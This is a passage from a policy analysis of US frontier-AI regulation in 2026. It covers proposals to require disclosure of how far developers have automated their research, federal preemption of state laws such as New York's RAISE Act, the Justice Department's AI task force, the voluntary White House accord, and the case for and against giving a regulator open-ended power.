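Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed something much closer to the example filing. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, adapts the SEC's quarterly and incident reports to AI research. The proposal would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential figures every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and would have four business days to report any material change in the level of automation between filings.

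ARI also proposes a partial solution to the measurement problem. Developers would mainly report figures that an outsider can audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories. Their own estimates, such as the hours a human researcher would have needed, would only be a supplement. Companies can log computing power far more easily than they can decide who deserves credit for an experiment. But computing power is an imperfect measure of contribution, since an idea that takes very little of it to test may matter more than a month of automated tuning. Each filing would therefore also report on human oversight, including the share of the models' autonomous output that people had checked.

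Under ARI's blueprint, Congress would put the four categories in the statute and leave subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines to the regulator. The regulator could then change how developers measure without adding a new subject. It could also add risks that every safety framework must address, but it couldn't remove the five that Congress listed. The blueprint isn't a bill, and ARI leaves the statutory wording for later.

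The developer Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators. It would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

### An industry body under the SEC

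Congress could instead give the power to an industry-run body supervised by the SEC. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) already writes and enforces rules for brokerages this way. People who had worked at AI companies could write better questions about research than a new government office, at least at first.

The constitutional objection is that Congress can't let private companies regulate their competitors. The Supreme Court struck down a coal-industry scheme partly for that reason in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). The usual reply is that a private body may help regulate if a government agency keeps the final decision. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted that argument about the private company that helps the FCC run its subsidy fund.

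An AI body whose new questions took effect only after the SEC approved them would probably pass that test. Its enforcement powers would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. ARI's blueprint avoids most of this problem by giving private verifiers no power to make rules and leaving every binding penalty to the government.

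### What a president can do alone

President Trump tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, he told the Attorney General to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

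The order didn't cancel any state law, because a president's instructions to federal officials can't override one. Under the US Constitution, only the Constitution itself, acts of Congress and treaties rank above state law. An agency's regulation can override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or violates the Constitution. Against a disclosure law, its lawyers would probably borrow xAI's free-speech arguments or claim that the law burdens interstate commerce.

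On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right that the statement couldn't do so by itself, since it would only explain how the agency reads the law. If a court agreed with that reading, it would be the federal statute that displaced the state law.

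The Justice Department's campaign has produced little legal precedent so far. The department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The department may have got much of what it wanted, but the case gave it no precedent to use against New York.

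In a memorandum of 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The new group took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* describes a wider job, mostly coordinating cases against people who misuse AI. The work still includes civil suits that the department brings, so the new task force could challenge a state law.

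Political pressure has worked at least as well as litigation. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But in June, the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

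Nobody appears to have sued over the RAISE Act. On 27 November, The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) listed it among the laws that New York's new enforcement unit would apply from 1 January, and reported no challenge. Developers may see little reason to sue yet, because most of the Act repeats duties they already have in California, but a new filing under section 1429 would give them a reason.

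### What Congress could displace

Congress can preempt state law directly, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan proposed a shorter freeze on state AI laws in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's own disclosure and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

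A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". One of them, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, welcoming uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state" patchwork.

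The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws. New York could argue that duties already in force when Congress acted aren't new. But the clause covers enforcement as well as adoption, and the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of its targets.

The example filing would be at risk of preemption on either reading. If the office adopted it after the federal bill became law, it would plainly be new. The clause also covers disclosures about a model's capabilities and training that relate to catastrophic risk. To justify the filing under section 1429, the office would have to connect research automation to catastrophic risk, and that connection would bring the filing within the federal clause.

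The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year to publish federal frameworks and register. If the clause reaches existing state laws, those developers could be bound by neither the state nor the federal requirements in the meantime. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, considers a worse outcome, in which the federal system displaces the state laws and then fails in court itself, and calls taking that risk "a bold bet".

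Trahan's November summary proposes replacing the clause with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law. Under ARI's proposal, a developer could satisfy a state requirement by complying with a federal one that covers the same conduct and is at least as protective.

The example filing could survive under either approach if the federal law required nothing similar, or something weaker. But it is hard to say which of two disclosure duties is more protective. A quarterly percentage shows how fast automation is increasing, while a yearly audit may show whether anyone is supervising it. A developer that had passed a federal audit could argue that the percentage New York requires added no protection, and a judge would have little basis for deciding whether that was true.

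### The voluntary alternative

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

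The accord has moved faster than any of the rulemakings, and it includes the kind of outside audit that New York's office probably couldn't require. Because the companies agreed to it, it avoids most of the legal objections to compelled disclosure. But the accord is only a promise, so a company that misses the December deadline violates no statute. It also applies only to the companies that signed it, and a later administration could lose interest in it, as happened with the 2024 reporting plan.

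### Should a regulator have an open-ended power?

The dispute over preemption is mostly about whether states or Congress should regulate. Legislators at either level also have to decide how much to leave to an agency.

The first argument for delegation is that regulators can act faster than legislatures. ARI argues that human oversight of AI research declines as automation grows, so good disclosure becomes harder to set up as the need for it increases. The facts can also change quickly. Fifteen days after its first public securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold, much too soon for a legislature to have added a disclosure question.

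Agencies can be slow too. The SEC spent two years writing a climate rule under which no company has filed. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's office, which would have 180 days to complete a long list of regulations. New York's office has very few staff. Delegation saves time mainly when an agency already has a working disclosure system and wants to add an item, as the SEC did with human capital in 2020.

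Supporters also argue that an agency can develop expertise that legislators lack. ARI accepts that the companies have the deepest technical knowledge, but says they should only advise on standards, not write them. A skeptic could answer that an agency that learns everything from the companies will ask only the questions they like. To prevent this, ARI would have government examiners test models and inspect developers directly, and would restrict staff from moving between the government and the companies. This would help, but it would take much more money and staff than a reporting office would.

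The third argument is that voluntary disclosure is uneven. Anthropic published figures on its use of Claude because it was selling shares, and a developer that stays private has no such reason. ARI says disclosure must be mandatory and uniform because developers have incentives to hide evidence about automated research. This argument supports requiring the information more strongly than it supports letting an agency decide what information to require. If Congress wants figures on automated research, it can write that requirement into the law, as Trahan apparently intends. It is easier to defend letting an agency decide how to measure automated research, since the measurements will need to change as research methods do.

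Opponents object first that nobody elected the regulator. Commissioner Hester Peirce made a similar objection to the SEC's cybersecurity rule. The objection may apply more strongly to the FRONTIER Act than to the SEC, because the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary. ARI's answer is to tie each power to criteria in the statute and end the whole system after nine years unless Congress renews it. An expiry date forces legislators to review what the agency has added, but Congress could also let a useful reporting system lapse through neglect, as the repeated short extensions of the Defense Production Act show.

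The industry's main complaint is uncertainty. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that states might define AI products differently and that companies need "a harmonized national approach". An open-ended power adds to the uncertainty, since developers can't know what a regulator will require later. Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections. A regulator can also give companies time to prepare. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a new threshold couldn't take effect until 180 days after publication.

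Developers also face uncertainty without such a law. ARI says the Trump administration has regularly used unspecified criteria to stop companies from releasing frontier models. A published reporting rule would be easier to plan for.

Schruers also warned that inconsistent rules would be especially costly for small businesses. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which Broadband Breakfast notes is CCIA's own assumption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the burden of one more report from a few very large developers. BIS's estimate for its quarterly survey, about 330 hours a year per company, is a better comparison. The burden would be a bigger concern if a regulator kept adding questions and never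 removed any.

The objection that officials could use these powers politically is harder to answer. An official who can decide what to ask can put the most awkward questions to companies the government dislikes, and critics fear similar selective use of the foreign-agent law. The FRONTIER Act makes such targeting more difficult by requiring a regulation for additional information, so that the same question goes to every company in the category. But the Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment of a single very large developer, for example to monitor a significant change in risk, and that power would be easier to use selectively.

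Even a general rule can single out one company when it covers so few. If only one developer had automated most of its research, a rule for developers that had done so would apply to it alone. That might be sensible, because that developer might also pose the greatest risk. ARI would keep the filings confidential and forbid penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, which would remove some of the incentive to misuse the filings. The company could also object during the comment period and then ask a court to examine the regulator's reasons. If the regulator sent its questions privately, as BIS planned to do in 2024, the company would find it much harder to show that it had been singled out.
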